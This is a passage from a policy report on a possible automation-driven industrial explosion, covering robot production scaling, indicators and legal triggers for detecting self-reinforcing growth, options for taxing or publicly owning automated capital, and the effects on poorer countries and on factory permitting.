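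Binder thinks that in the early years investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise, and more people might work in factories while the boom lasted. A finance ministry could therefore miss the boom if it watched for the cheap goods and mass layoffs that most people expect from automation.

### How fast people can build robots today

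Before robots can build robots in large numbers, people have to build the first few million. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimate that the average doubling time of robot production is about three years, though it varies greatly between types of robot.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of production |
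|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Denain and Rivière distrust the humanoid trend because a few thousand machines are easy to double and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. The quadruped trend is more reliable because firms buy these robots for inspection and security work.

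If a breakthrough made humanoid robots able to do most manual jobs, robot output could not rise much above its present trend until new factories opened. Building one takes six to nine months at best in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although American carmakers have converted existing plants in six to ten months. A government would therefore see factory construction and component orders well before it saw the additional robots.

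The precision reducer, a gearbox between a motor and a joint, is the component most likely to run short. It trades the motor's speed for turning force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. Each humanoid needs six planetary reducers, the type that bears the load in its thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, the type common in elbows. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers and about 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. The supply of either type limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every reducer went into a humanoid.

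That ceiling can rise. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on present plans, and think a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold. If the surge came at the end of 2027, they consider 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030, which is roughly compatible with Binder's 20 million robots in the fourth year. They assume human managers and workers throughout and leave out robots that help build robots, so their figures describe how the first wave would start.

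### The newest counts

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, publishes the main count of factory robots each September. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts installations in 2025 at more than 600,000, up 11 per cent, and the number of robots at work at about 5 million, up 9 per cent. At 9 per cent a year, the number at work would double in eight years. The rise in installations partly reflects a weak 2024. IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) puts that year's installations at 542,000, 2 per cent below the 2022 peak. Installations therefore rose by only about 9 per cent from 2022 to 2025. The forecast of 806,000 installations in 2029 also implies steady, ordinary growth.

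Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) cites federation figures showing that Chinese robot installations in metals and machinery rose 44 per cent in 2025, to 78,700. This figure deserves more attention because a self-replicating industry would need robots in the factories that make machines. But it shows only one year's growth, and the category covers ordinary metal goods as well as machine tools.

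Nobody knows how many humanoid robots companies have shipped. Smart Analytics Global, a research firm, counted 19,100 in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). IDC counted more than 19,000 from China alone. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives that as 77.9 per cent of the total, which implies more than 24,000 worldwide. A Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 for Chinese vendors, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The two firms that compared the half-year with the same months of 2025 both found that shipments had nearly quadrupled,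 so the doubling time of around six months is more certain than the total.

Counterpoint expects shipments of more than 50,000 for the whole year, about three times the 2025 total. If shipments kept tripling each year, they would reach the current limit set by reducers in about two years.

Few of these machines do productive work. According to Counterpoint figures in Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, *全球機器人上半年出貨飆增三倍 陸企包辦五強* (2026), over 60 per cent of shipments went to entertainment, research, education and data collection, 13 per cent to manufacturing and 5 per cent to warehouses. That is about 2,900 new humanoids in manufacturing, compared with 5 million ordinary industrial robots. Smart Analytics Global says over 70 per cent went to "industrial and commercial applications", which may include robots that greet shoppers or dance on stage. Carmakers testing humanoids usually have fewer than ten, according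 to Bulgaria's Таралеж, *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* (2026).

### Robots that make robots

Robots already help make robots. The Chinese company UBTech has opened a plant where humanoids assemble humanoids, according to *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend* (2026), an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. The International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026) includes a photograph of the Japanese firm Yaskawa's robots assembling other robots. A government can learn little from such cases unless it also knows how many hours people still work to make each robot.

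The American company Agility Robotics plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, its humanoid robot factory, and make 10,000 robots a year. At 2,000 working hours per person per year, that is roughly 100 hours of labour per robot, or about 170 if the plant reaches only 60 per cent of its target, as Denain and Rivière assume. Their own estimate for a much larger industry, based on car and battery plants, works out at 8 to 24 hours. RoboFab currently makes 150 to 500 robots a year, so all these figures are based on plans and extrapolations.

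A hundred hours is very little, since a robot that could replace a person and worked around the clock would put in that many in just over four days. But the figure leaves out the people who make the reducers, motors and steel, whose hours can be estimated with input-output tables. In the two-industry economy of the previous section, a $30,000 robot uses $9,000 of materials, and the materials industry must produce $11,250 to supply them, because it uses some of its own output. If people work four hours per $1,000 of materials, that adds 45 hours to the 100 in assembly. Even if assembly were fully automated, each robot would still take those 45 hours of human work.

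This total gives a simple test. If output doubles and each robot still takes 145 hours, the industry needs twice as many workers, and it will run short of them as every industry has before. Output can keep doubling with the same workforce only if the total halves each time, to about 73 hours, then 36, then 18.

### Five indicators

The table sets out five measurements that could show whether growth had begun to feed itself.

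| Indicator | Where it stands | What an explosion would look like | Who publishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot doubling time | About 8 years for industrial robots at work, about 6 months for humanoid shipments | All the main types doubling about yearly, with millions already doing useful work | IFR, yearly; market-research firms for humanoids |
| Human hours per robot | About 100 planned at one assembly plant | Total for the whole supply chain halves each time output doubles | No regular series |
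| Share of output going to machinery and metals | 1.1% and 0.6% in the United States | Rising towards 17% and 7% | US Bureau of Economic Analysis |
| Power capacity | Physical output as a whole doubles every few decades | Doubles in about four years, then in two | National energy agencies |
| Plant construction time | 6 to 12 months in China, two years or more in most Western countries | 3 to 6 months for ordinary plants | Companies, plant by plant |

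Any of them could mislead somebody who relied on it alone.

Robot numbers can double quickly without an industrial explosion because investors are excited. Shares in Unitree, one of the two largest humanoid makers, soared on their stock-market debut and then fell sharply, and Chinese regulators have begun to restrain the rush of humanoid companies to list. Production can also grow fast to meet temporary demand. Denain and Rivière calculate that American tank output rose about 4.5-fold a year during the Second World War, and wartime production dropped steeply once the demand disappeared. Conversely, an industrial explosion could be missed, because self-driving excavators and automated machine tools may not appear in robot statistics.

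Human hours per robot would fall if a company bought parts it used to make, so the count has to include hours worked at suppliers. They could also fall severalfold if AI systems coached workers to be more efficient, but that gain would come only once. The count also has to include remote operators, because otherwise a factory run by people in another country would look automated.

The machinery share is a ratio of money values, and Binder warns against reading it too literally because prices would shift. Early in the boom, scarce machines would become more expensive, raising the share even if factories made no more of them. Later, automated factories might make machines so cheaply that the share fell while the number of machines grew rapidly. A rearmament programme would also raise the share, and it could stay low in a country that imported its machines. Binder's detailed tables date from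 2017, so an agency would need a more up-to-date series, such as monthly orders for machine tools counted in units.

Power capacity is harder to overstate, because it is easy to check whether a power station exists. But new data centres could raise it even if no new robots were built, and it would be the last of the five indicators to rise. A government that waited for power capacity to double would be about four years into the explosion, with two years until the next doubling.

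Reported construction times depend heavily on who is counting and what start date they use. Binder gives 168 days for Tesla's Shanghai factory, while Denain and Rivière give eight months from breaking ground to trial production for the same plant. Human crews built it that fast, so a fast build does not show that robots did the work, and a slow one may only mean that a permit was late.

### Watching the feedback

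The simple model at the start of this section suggests a better way to tell a bubble from a feedback loop, which is to measure how much of its new capital the automated sector builds for itself. The model's equation adds $gK$, which the sector builds, to $sY$, which outsiders pay for, and the sector's share of the total is $1 - e^{-gt}$. At a growth rate of 0.6, that is 45 per cent after one year, 70 per cent after two and 83 per cent after three, however much outsiders invest. In a pure investment bubble the share stays near zero, even if spending is enormous. A real sector would take longer to reach these shares, because it would have to buy many parts from ordinary factories at first. Statistical agencies could still measure the share by asking automated plants how much of their new machinery came from other automated plants.

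*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, gives governments similar advice about competition in AGI. It recommends watching which feedback loops are active and how strong they are, instead of waiting for capability milestones. To do this, governments would monitor how fast firms deploy AI, how heavily they reinvest in hardware, and how much they learn from deployment. For robots, a milestone might be a humanoid that can wire a house, but its existence wouldn't show whether its owners were using the proceeds to build more robot factories. Sytsma's subject is rival economic blocs, and his model doesn't include robot factories, so his advice applies to robots only by analogy.

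Sytsma also warns that waiting for certainty is itself a choice, and that the harm it does grows faster the longer it lasts. In his simulations, a trailing bloc intervenes once the leader's income is five times its own. When AI research was accelerating itself, the strongest package of restrictions kept the gap below a hundredfold in only about 12 per cent of cases. When the lead came from reinvestment and deployment, the same package succeeded in 93 per cent, though this group contained only about 80 simulated cases. An industrial explosion is closer to the reinvestment cases, which is mildly encouraging. In those cases, strong restrictions also worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, so his general conclusion that the timing of restrictions matters more than their strength fits them less well.

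### Writing a trigger into law

Sytsma recommends "prepositioned options", responses that a government prepares before it needs them. One such option is a law with a trigger. The law would name a measurement, the agency that takes it, a threshold, and what happens when the agency reports that industry has crossed the threshold. Legislators would argue about the threshold while the stakes were still hypothetical.

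The threshold has to allow for delay. If capacity doubles every $T$ years and an effective response comes $L$ years after capacity crosses the threshold, capacity will have grown by a factor of $2^{L/T}$ in the meantime. The robot federation publishes its count almost nine months after the year it describes. With yearly doubling, capacity would already be 1.7 times the published figure on the day of release. If the law required a second yearly count as confirmation, capacity would be 3.3 times the first figure by the time the second came out. Lawmakers would have to set the threshold below the level that worried them by the same factor, or require manufacturers to report monthly.

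A draft trigger can be tested on cases whose outcome is known. If the trigger were a doubling in under a year of production of any type of robot or vehicle, humanoid robots would already have met it, as would American tanks in the 1940s. A minimum size, such as a million machines doing paid work, would exclude today's humanoids. Requiring that total human hours in the supply chain stayed level while output doubled would exclude the tanks, since wartime plants hired huge numbers of workers. Together, the three conditions make false alarms less likely, but they are also easier to evade, because a company could keep unnecessary staff or classify its robots as something else. The agency would therefore need the power to inspect plants and change the definitions.

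False alarms will happen anyway, which is a reason to make the first consequences mild. Crossing a low threshold might only release money for the agency to hire inspectors and require companies to report more often. Crossing a higher one could trigger more burdensome measures, such as limits on new plants, unless the legislature voted within 30 days to stop them.

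## Deciding who owns automated factories and robots

Most households live on wages, and labour now receives about two-thirds of output. In a fully automated economy, that share would go to whoever owned the robots, factories and power plants. The owners would also decide how much of each year's output went to people and how much went into more machines. A government would therefore have to settle ownership early in an industrial explosion.

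### Income would follow the machines

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more than other people and earn more on their savings. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) argues that he was wrong about the past but is probably right about an automated future. Machines have needed workers to operate them, so when the rich accumulated more machines, each machine earned less and wages rose. This has kept capital's share of income in rich countries between 20 and 40 per cent. If robots could operate the extra machines instead, capital's share would rise towards 100 per cent.

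This argument requires automation to be nearly complete. If some important goods and services still had to be produced by people, demand for their work would rise sharply, and Trammell and Patel accept that labour's share of income might even grow.

Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from wealth and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to 0.75. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But people hold very different assets. The poorest half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, and a house does not help a robot factory produce anything. Some 42 per cent of Americans own no shares at all. Share ownership has a Gini coefficient above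 0.9, and Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality could settle at around 0.95 even if everybody saved at the same rate, and would keep rising if the rich saved more.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that Trammell and Patel's essay fails to separate several questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who actually pays a tax. The objection is fair, since Trammell and Patel could be right about inequality but wrong about the remedy.

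Governments would lose revenue as wages shrank. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that the most a state can raise by taxing labour, as a share of output, falls to zero as capital's share of income approaches one. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues for taxing the use of AI models, give the ceiling as

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)},$$

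where $\alpha$ is capital's share of income and $\varepsilon$ measures how much taxable work people give up when the tax rises. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, the ceiling is half of all output when capital's share is one-third, as it is now. It drops to just under 10 per cent when capital's share is 90 per cent, and to 1 per cent when capital's share is 99 per cent. No government could get near the first of these in practice, because it would have to take about three-quarters of every wage.

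### The petrostate argument

Binder thinks the change would go deeper than tax revenue. His argument has four steps.

1. Governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers.
2. This need gives citizens a hold over their rulers, and political accountability partly rests on it.
3. In a fully automated economy, a state could get its revenue from machines and fight with them, so it would no longer need its citizens for either purpose.
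4. Rulers who live on oil revenue can already afford to ignore their people, and often do.

He concludes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate", though he adds that none of this is inevitable.

If automation were complete, states would almost by definition stop needing taxpayers and soldiers. It is harder to establish that needing them made states accountable to their citizens. Income taxes and mass armies spread alongside the vote in many countries, but people also won rights through strikes, churches and courts, and many democracies have abolished conscription without becoming less democratic. The state's need for its citizens is probably one of several things that keep it accountable, and nobody knows how much that need matters.

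Norway is a counterexample to Binder's argument. Its oil fund supports a generous welfare state, as Prospect notes, and Norwegians can still vote their government out. Alaska's smaller Permanent Fund pays each resident about $1,000 a year. A defender of Binder's argument can reply that Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, so its voters could set the rules for the money. Norway also still needs its people to pay income tax, staff the ministries and work on the rigs, while a fully automated state would not. Norway is therefore good evidence that strong institutions can survive a windfall, but weaker evidence about a state that doesn't need its citizens at all.

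The cases on the other side are also mixed. Irwin and colleagues cite Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that depend on oil revenue, and write that most of their citizens are in "abject poverty". That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens while giving them little political say. A state that no longer needed its people might still provide for them well. Even so, Irwin and colleagues sensibly conclude that legislatures should pass tax laws for automation while governments still have a reason to care what citizens want.

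Binder's argument also applies to who should own the machines. A government would depend on the owners for tax revenue whether a few companies owned most of the machines or most citizens owned some. If the government owned the machines itself, it could pay its police without anyone's consent, unless courts and elections could stop it from spending the money. Public ownership alone is therefore no protection, and could make the problem worse in a country without strong institutions.

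### Leaving ownership private and taxing it

The smallest legal change would leave the machines in private hands and tax their owners every year to fund income or services for the public. Korinek and Lockwood prefer a consumption tax for as long as people still consume most of what the economy produces. A consumption tax at a constant rate is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth, so it does not discourage investment. It has a serious weakness when growth is high, because an owner who reinvests everything owes nothing until the owner or an heir decides to spend.

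Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend taxing capital at a later stage, when AGI systems produce most value and absorb a growing share of resources themselves. They treat this as a harvesting problem, in which a society decides how much of a growing stock to take each year. In a simple version, the best yearly tax equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 per cent. In an economy growing at 0.7 a year, this tax would lower the growth rate to 0.66 and lengthen the doubling time by about three weeks.

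The 4 per cent depends on how much extra income is worth to people who are already rich. A standard growth formula gives the best harvest as

$$h = r - \frac{r-\rho}{\theta},$$

where $r$ is the yearly return on capital, $\rho$ is the discount rate and $\theta$ measures how quickly extra income loses its value. When an extra dollar is worth half as much to somebody twice as rich, $\theta$ is 1 and the harvest is 4 per cent. When it is worth a quarter as much, $\theta$ is 2, and with a return of 0.7 the harvest jumps to 37 per cent of the stock, more than half of what the machines earn. Economists use both values. At ordinary growth rates the choice matters much less: with a return of 6 per cent, the second value gives a harvest of 5 per cent.

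Owners could also escape a national tax by building in other countries. Trammell and Patel conclude that a global and steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop extreme inequality, unless the rich became unusually generous. In a summary of their essay reposted by OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, they worry that tax havens could quickly grow from outposts into most of the world economy. If owners kept their existing plants but built all new ones in low-tax countries, those countries would indeed hold half the world's automated capacity once it had doubled, which would take about a year. A large country with cheap energy could become such a haven, but a small island could not, because factories need ore, ports, power and land.

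### Taxing robots and tokens

A robot tax charges a company roughly as much tax for an automated worker as it would have paid for a human one. Irwin and colleagues explain that tax systems usually tax labour more than capital, which gives firms a reason to automate even where machines are no better than people. Governments could correct this by charging companies that lay off workers, refusing tax deductions for automation or cutting payroll taxes. Korinek and Lockwood warn that taxing robots would distort investment while people are still the main consumers, and would save such taxes for when they no longer are.

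The tax base is also small. Robots are only 1.4 per cent of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so a tax that doubled the price of every robot would raise about that share of output, even if nobody evaded it by classifying robots as machine tools. A tax on the work that robots do would raise more at first, but its revenue per robot would decline as robots multiplied and the price of their work fell.

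Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process, and AI companies already bill customers by the token. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge at the point of sale, so that a company would owe the government a share of the price of the tokens it sells, such as 10 per cent. Cloud companies, which run the models, would check the reported token counts from outside the model. If that failed, they would use average rates for each type of model, and as a last resort they would inspect the model's internal workings. The country where people use the AI would collect the money, so a poor country without data centres would still get some.

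Token taxes suit an economy in which AI mostly serves people directly, but they would miss nearly all of an economy that mostly builds machines. Both papers propose taxing only final use, so that the tax does not make production more expensive. This would exempt a chatbot that one business sells to another, as well as the AI that runs a steel mill or plans a robot factory. Companies that run models on their own computers are another gap, which Irwin and colleagues leave as an open research problem.

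### A public wealth fund

Under a public wealth fund, the state holds shares on behalf of its citizens and pays them some of the returns. Shareholders bear the cost if the state takes the shares as a tax, and taxpayers bear it if the state buys them. The best-known plan from an AI company is OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which OpenAI calls "intentionally early and exploratory". Its central proposal is a fund that would give every citizen, including those who own no shares, "a stake in AI-driven economic growth" (quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). Policymakers and AI companies would decide together how to finance it. OpenAI also proposes higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, and possibly "taxes related to automated labor" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). It asks employers to pass on savings from AI through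 better benefits and trials of a four-day week.

OpenAI's proposals include no tax rate, fund size or source of funding, according to *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), an AI-written wiki entry that quotes OpenAI's document at length. OpenAI concedes that the gains could concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI", but it does not say what it would contribute. The company has an interest in how governments tax AI, so the document is better evidence of what it would accept than of what would work.

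The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, would give the public a 50 per cent stake in the biggest AI companies (Fortune, 2026). His Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 per cent yearly dividend would pay every American more than $1,000. Sanders points out in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed public funds with stakes in AI. The LPE Project, a network of law and political economy scholars, explains that existing shareholders would bear the cost, because the new public shares would reduce the value and influence of theirs.

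Sanders's fund would hold shares only in AI companies, but an industrial explosion would put most of the new capital elsewhere. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, data centres take 0.5 per cent of output and construction almost 20 per cent. The fund would own little of this new capital unless AI companies also bought the factories or took most of the factories' profits by charging for AI. Sanders would also make large companies separate their AI businesses from the rest, and the public would get shares in the AI part. A company could then put its robot factories in the other part. OpenAI's plan would allow a wider range of holdings, because its fund "could invest in diversified, long-term assets", as quoted in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*.

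### How a public stake shrinks

Suppose a fund holds $10 out of every $100 of automated capital, and all capital earns 70 per cent a year, compounded continuously. Private owners use all their profits to buy newly issued shares in new factories, while the fund pays out all its returns and buys none. After five years, private capital has grown 33-fold, from $90 to about $2,980. The fund still has $10, so its share has fallen from 10 per cent to 0.3 per cent.

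If the fund pays out half its returns, its capital grows at 0.35 a year and reaches about $58 after five years, or 1.9 per cent of the total. With $p$ as the fraction paid out and $g$ as the return, the ratio of public to private capital shrinks by a factor of $e^{-pgt}$ after $t$ years. At today's returns, a fund can pay out most of its income for decades and keep most of its share, but at 0.7 a year the same payout leaves it with almost none of that share within one parliament.

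The table compares these funds with taxes that start at a similar level. It assumes that owners pay the taxes, reinvest everything else and do not move abroad.

| Arrangement, per $100 of initial capital | Yearly payment to the public at the start | Yearly payment after five years | Public share of capital after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund with 10%, paying out everything | $7 | $7 | 0.3% |
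| Fund with 10%, paying out half | $3.50 | $20 | 1.9% |
| Fund with 10%, paying out nothing | $0 | $0 | 10% |
| 10% tax on returns | $7 | $163 | none |
| 4% yearly tax on capital | $4 | $108 | none |

Within two years, the fund that pays out half would be paying citizens more than the fund that pays out a larger share, and in less than four it would have paid them more in total. The taxes do far better than either fund because they apply to every new factory as soon as it earns something, while a fund owns a share of new factories only if it invests in them. But a later government can repeal the taxes.

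A recurring levy would combine the two. In 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a yearly tax of 2.5 per cent of large companies' market value, payable in shares. In the example, a fund that received these shares and paid out all its returns would settle at about 3.6 per cent of capital instead of shrinking to nothing. Sanders's fund would start with half the shares and pay out only 5 per cent of its value a year, so its stake would fall slowly, from 50 per cent to about 44 per cent after five years at the same growth rate. It would still need a share of any new companies.

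Companies can also prevent dilution by financing new factories from their own profits instead of issuing shares. Somebody who owned 10 per cent of the firm before still owns 10 per cent afterwards, however large it has become. But a public fund that holds the shares gets no cash in the meantime, and if it sells some to pay citizens, its stake shrinks just as it would with a full payout. Retained earnings also don't protect the fund against dilution by new firms. Trammell and Patel expect start-ups built around AI to grow fastest, and these are mostly private companies that ordinary investors cannot buy into. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital has already risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. A public fund would have to hold shares in such firms from the beginning, or collect new shares from every firm once it reached a certain size.

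### State stakes in particular companies

A government can also buy shares in individual companies, as the United States has done with more than twenty firms during President Trump's second term, according to the LPE Project. Taxpayers finance these purchases, and the government gains if the shares pay dividends or rise in value. Fortune (2026) reports that the income goes back to the government with no set purpose, so no rule directs it to people who lose their jobs. Vice President JD Vance indicated in June 2026 that the White House would also support owning shares in AI companies. Altman has suggested giving the government 5 per cent of OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report cited in Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*.

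An article in The Fulcrum objects to that plan because a single gift would run out after about ten years. It proposes that the government instead sell ten-year Treasury notes every month and invest the proceeds in a permanent fund. This could be very profitable if the government borrowed before an industrial explosion, since it would pay a few per cent a year in interest and earn 70 per cent on the assets. Borrowing would fail if the government waited until the boom was obvious, because nobody would lend at 4 per cent when a robot factory offered far more.

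Government ownership also gives regulators a reason to be lenient. Prospect doubts that the federal government could responsibly regulate an industry in which it had invested. The conflict would worsen as the industry grew, because refusing a permit or closing a polluting plant would cost the treasury part of an investment that doubled every year.

### Auctioned permits

A government could limit the number of automated machines, auction permits to operate them, and divide the proceeds among citizens. The limit would make permits scarce and so create a rent, meaning a return above what an owner needs in order to invest. Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing rents because such taxes do not discourage anything useful. An auction would collect the rent for the public instead of leaving it to the firms that happen to hold permits.

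By Binder's figures, a robot costs $30,000 and does about $260,000 worth of work in a year, so a company could pay up to $230,000 for a one-year permit and still cover the robot's cost. A million permits would raise as much as $230 billion, or nearly $700 for each American. The permit price would fall as robots multiplied and their work became cheaper. Permits would be worth almost nothing if the government stopped limiting the number of robots, so a permit dividend would last only as long as the limit. Consumers would also pay more for goods and houses because there would be fewer robots to build them. A government that relied on the income might keep the limit too tight, and firms that already held permits would support it.

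Permanent permits would have the same problem as the single gift, because whoever bought them in the first year would keep the gains from later growth. Annual leases avoid this. Plan A, a proposal for states to agree on growth limits, also relies on permits.

### Accounts in people's own names

Each citizen could have an account that holds shares, instead of one public fund holding them for everyone. Korinek and Lockwood call this Universal Basic Capital and list it among the measures to take in advance, alongside wealth funds and voluntary promises by companies to share exceptional profits. They argue that ownership insures people when nobody knows how far AI will advance. Any of the taxes or levies above could fund the accounts. A government would find it harder to take away people's property than to stop a yearly payment, so accounts probably answer the petrostate argument better than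 a fund that ministers control.

High growth would quickly make the accounts unequal. Suppose two people each have $1,000 in shares that return 70% a year, compounded continuously. One spends all the returns and still has $1,000 after five years. The other reinvests them and has about $33,000 after five years and about $1.1 million after ten. Trammell and Patel predict the same for the whole economy, with the people who save most eventually owning almost everything. Requiring everyone to reinvest at least half would slow the divergence, but it would stop poor people from spending some of their own money. Each year's newborns would also need larger grants than the last to start level with their neighbours.

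Governments could reasonably combine these arrangements, because a fund or accounts would give citizens property that does not depend on next year's budget, while a tax would reach new factories that no fund had bought into. Nobody has tested either in an economy that doubles every year. Korinek and Lockwood favour setting up the ownership schemes first because they distort the economy less than taxes on ordinary returns. They disclose that Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council and that Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

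### Consumption against growth

Paying citizens means deciding how much of the economy's output they should consume now and how much should be reinvested in growth. If an economy reinvests half its output and doubles every 20 months, as in Binder's example, the goods and services reaching people would also double every 20 months. The table extends his example to two other reinvestment shares, assuming that growth is proportional to the share reinvested. It starts with a fully automated economy that has an output of 100.

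| Share reinvested | Doubling time | Goods to people at the start | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40 months | 75 | 212 | 600 |
| 50% | 20 months | 50 | 400 | 3,200 |
| 75% | 13 months | 25 | 566 | 12,800 |

People in the economy that reinvests three-quarters would at first consume half as much as those in the economy that reinvests half. Their consumption would catch up after about three years and four months, and their total consumption since the start would be higher after nearly five years. That is an unusually large and quick return on waiting. But a pensioner might not live another five years, and a family that has just lost its wages couldn't wait three, so the people who most need early payments have the strongest case against reinvesting more.

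Binder expects some squeeze of this kind early in the build-out, because resources that people would otherwise consume would go into robots, factories and chips. Reinvesting three-quarters instead of half would also make land and energy use grow about one and a half times as fast, and a government might prefer the slower path for that reason alone.

Binder expects that companies and countries would reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another, so half is a cautious guess for the share reinvested. If he is right, competition would set the pace and voters would have little influence over it. The figure for goods going to people is also a total, so it could grow even if almost everything went to a few thousand owners. Only ownership and tax arrangements would determine who received the goods.

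### Countries that own few machines

Most of these schemes would divide one country's gains among its own citizens. Sanders's fund would pay Americans, and OpenAI's document focuses on the United States, though it says the conversation must eventually be global. For the past 75 years or so, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they could combine imported machines with workers they had been using inefficiently. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to end this catch-up, since cheap labour would no longer be an advantage. Incomes per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country started with.

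Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) puts numbers on the loss. Coefficient Giving is a philanthropic funder that also employs Binder, so the two analyses share an institutional outlook, although their methods differ. Its model treats an economy as a list of tasks, of which machines do a fraction $f$ and people do the rest:

$$Y = \left(\frac{K}{f}\right)^{f}\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{1-f}.$$

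As $f$ rises, growth speeds up. Poor countries follow the same path as rich ones, but $D$ years later. Four things could cause the delay. Rich economies do more of the office work that AI automates first. Poor countries pay higher interest on the money they borrow to buy machines. They also lack the reliable electricity, existing factories and experienced managers that robots need. Finally, their low wages make automation unprofitable. A robot that costs $50,000 a year to run would save an employer $15,000 in Seattle, where the worker it replaces earns $65,000. In Lilongwe, Malawi, where the worker earns $2,000, the robot would cost the employer $48,000 more than the worker.

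The model turns that cost gap into a delay. If the cost of machines halves every $h$ years, and a country faces a ratio of machine cost to labour cost $c$ times worse than the leaders do, then

$$D = h\log_2 c .$$

A tenfold disadvantage and a three-year halving time give a delay of ten years. Coefficient Giving's central guess, based on history, is also ten years. Computers and mobile phones reached poor countries six to eight years after rich ones. But smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa, and industrial machines are more expensive than phones.

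In the central scenario, rich economies take 15 years to automate fully and then grow at 18 per cent a year. After 25 years, the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China have about a fifth of the income they would have had with no delay. Ten years of growth at 18 per cent multiplies income by 5.2, which explains most of this gap. Coefficient Giving values each year of faster adoption at about $42.6 trillion in today's money, more than a third of the world's current annual output.

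The gap would be far wider at the speeds in Binder's calculations. If the leaders' economies doubled every 20 months throughout a ten-year delay, they would grow 64-fold, although this measures physical output, not income. The model also leaves out much of the benefit from trade, which could bring poor countries cheap medicines and machines. Coefficient Giving thinks trade would help, but expects strong demand for only a few of poor countries' exports, chiefly minerals, energy and tourism. The conclusion would be much weaker if robots turned out to be bad at physical work, because countries with many young workers could specialise in that work.

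The economist Rasmus Andersen, commenting on a draft, thought a fixed delay was too optimistic. Many countries have still not fully adopted electricity, and those that did catch up usually began by selling goods made with cheap labour, a step that automation could remove. Coefficient Giving agrees that some countries might never reach the same level of automation, and says this would strengthen its case for helping them adopt sooner.

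It has not yet said which policies would work. The ownership arrangements offer some options. A country with ore or strong sunlight could ask for a percentage of output or shares in the automated mine instead of a fixed fee, because a fee agreed in the first year would be trivial by the fifth. Token taxes would give the country revenue from the AI its people use, but not from factories abroad. The country could also buy shares in foreign companies before their value rose, but the countries that most need the shares have the least money to buy them. They would need rich countries to give them shares, and no bill or company proposal described here includes such a gift.

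## Granting permits when construction keeps doubling

Officials have to decide where each automated factory can go and on what conditions. A permit office can take two years to review a large plant today because the industry around it barely changes in that time. If capacity doubled every year, the industry would be four times as large by the time the office decided.

### How a plant gets permission today

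A company that wants to build a large factory in the United States may need four kinds of approval from more than one office, and it can pursue several of them at once.

1. The town or county has to accept the plant under its zoning rules, which say what owners can do with each piece of land.
2. A plant that will emit a lot of pollution needs an air permit before construction starts, under a part of the Clean Air Act called New Source Review. State agencies issue most of these permits.
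3. The local utility or the grid operator has to agree to connect the plant.
4. If the project needs a federal permit, federal money or federal land, the agency involved may have to study the environmental effects first, under the National Environmental Policy Act.

The federal study has three levels. The simplest takes agencies days or weeks, according to the Clean Air Task Force (2026), an environmental group. The middle level, an environmental assessment, has a legal limit of one year. A full environmental impact statement has a limit of two years, or three for extraordinarily complex cases.

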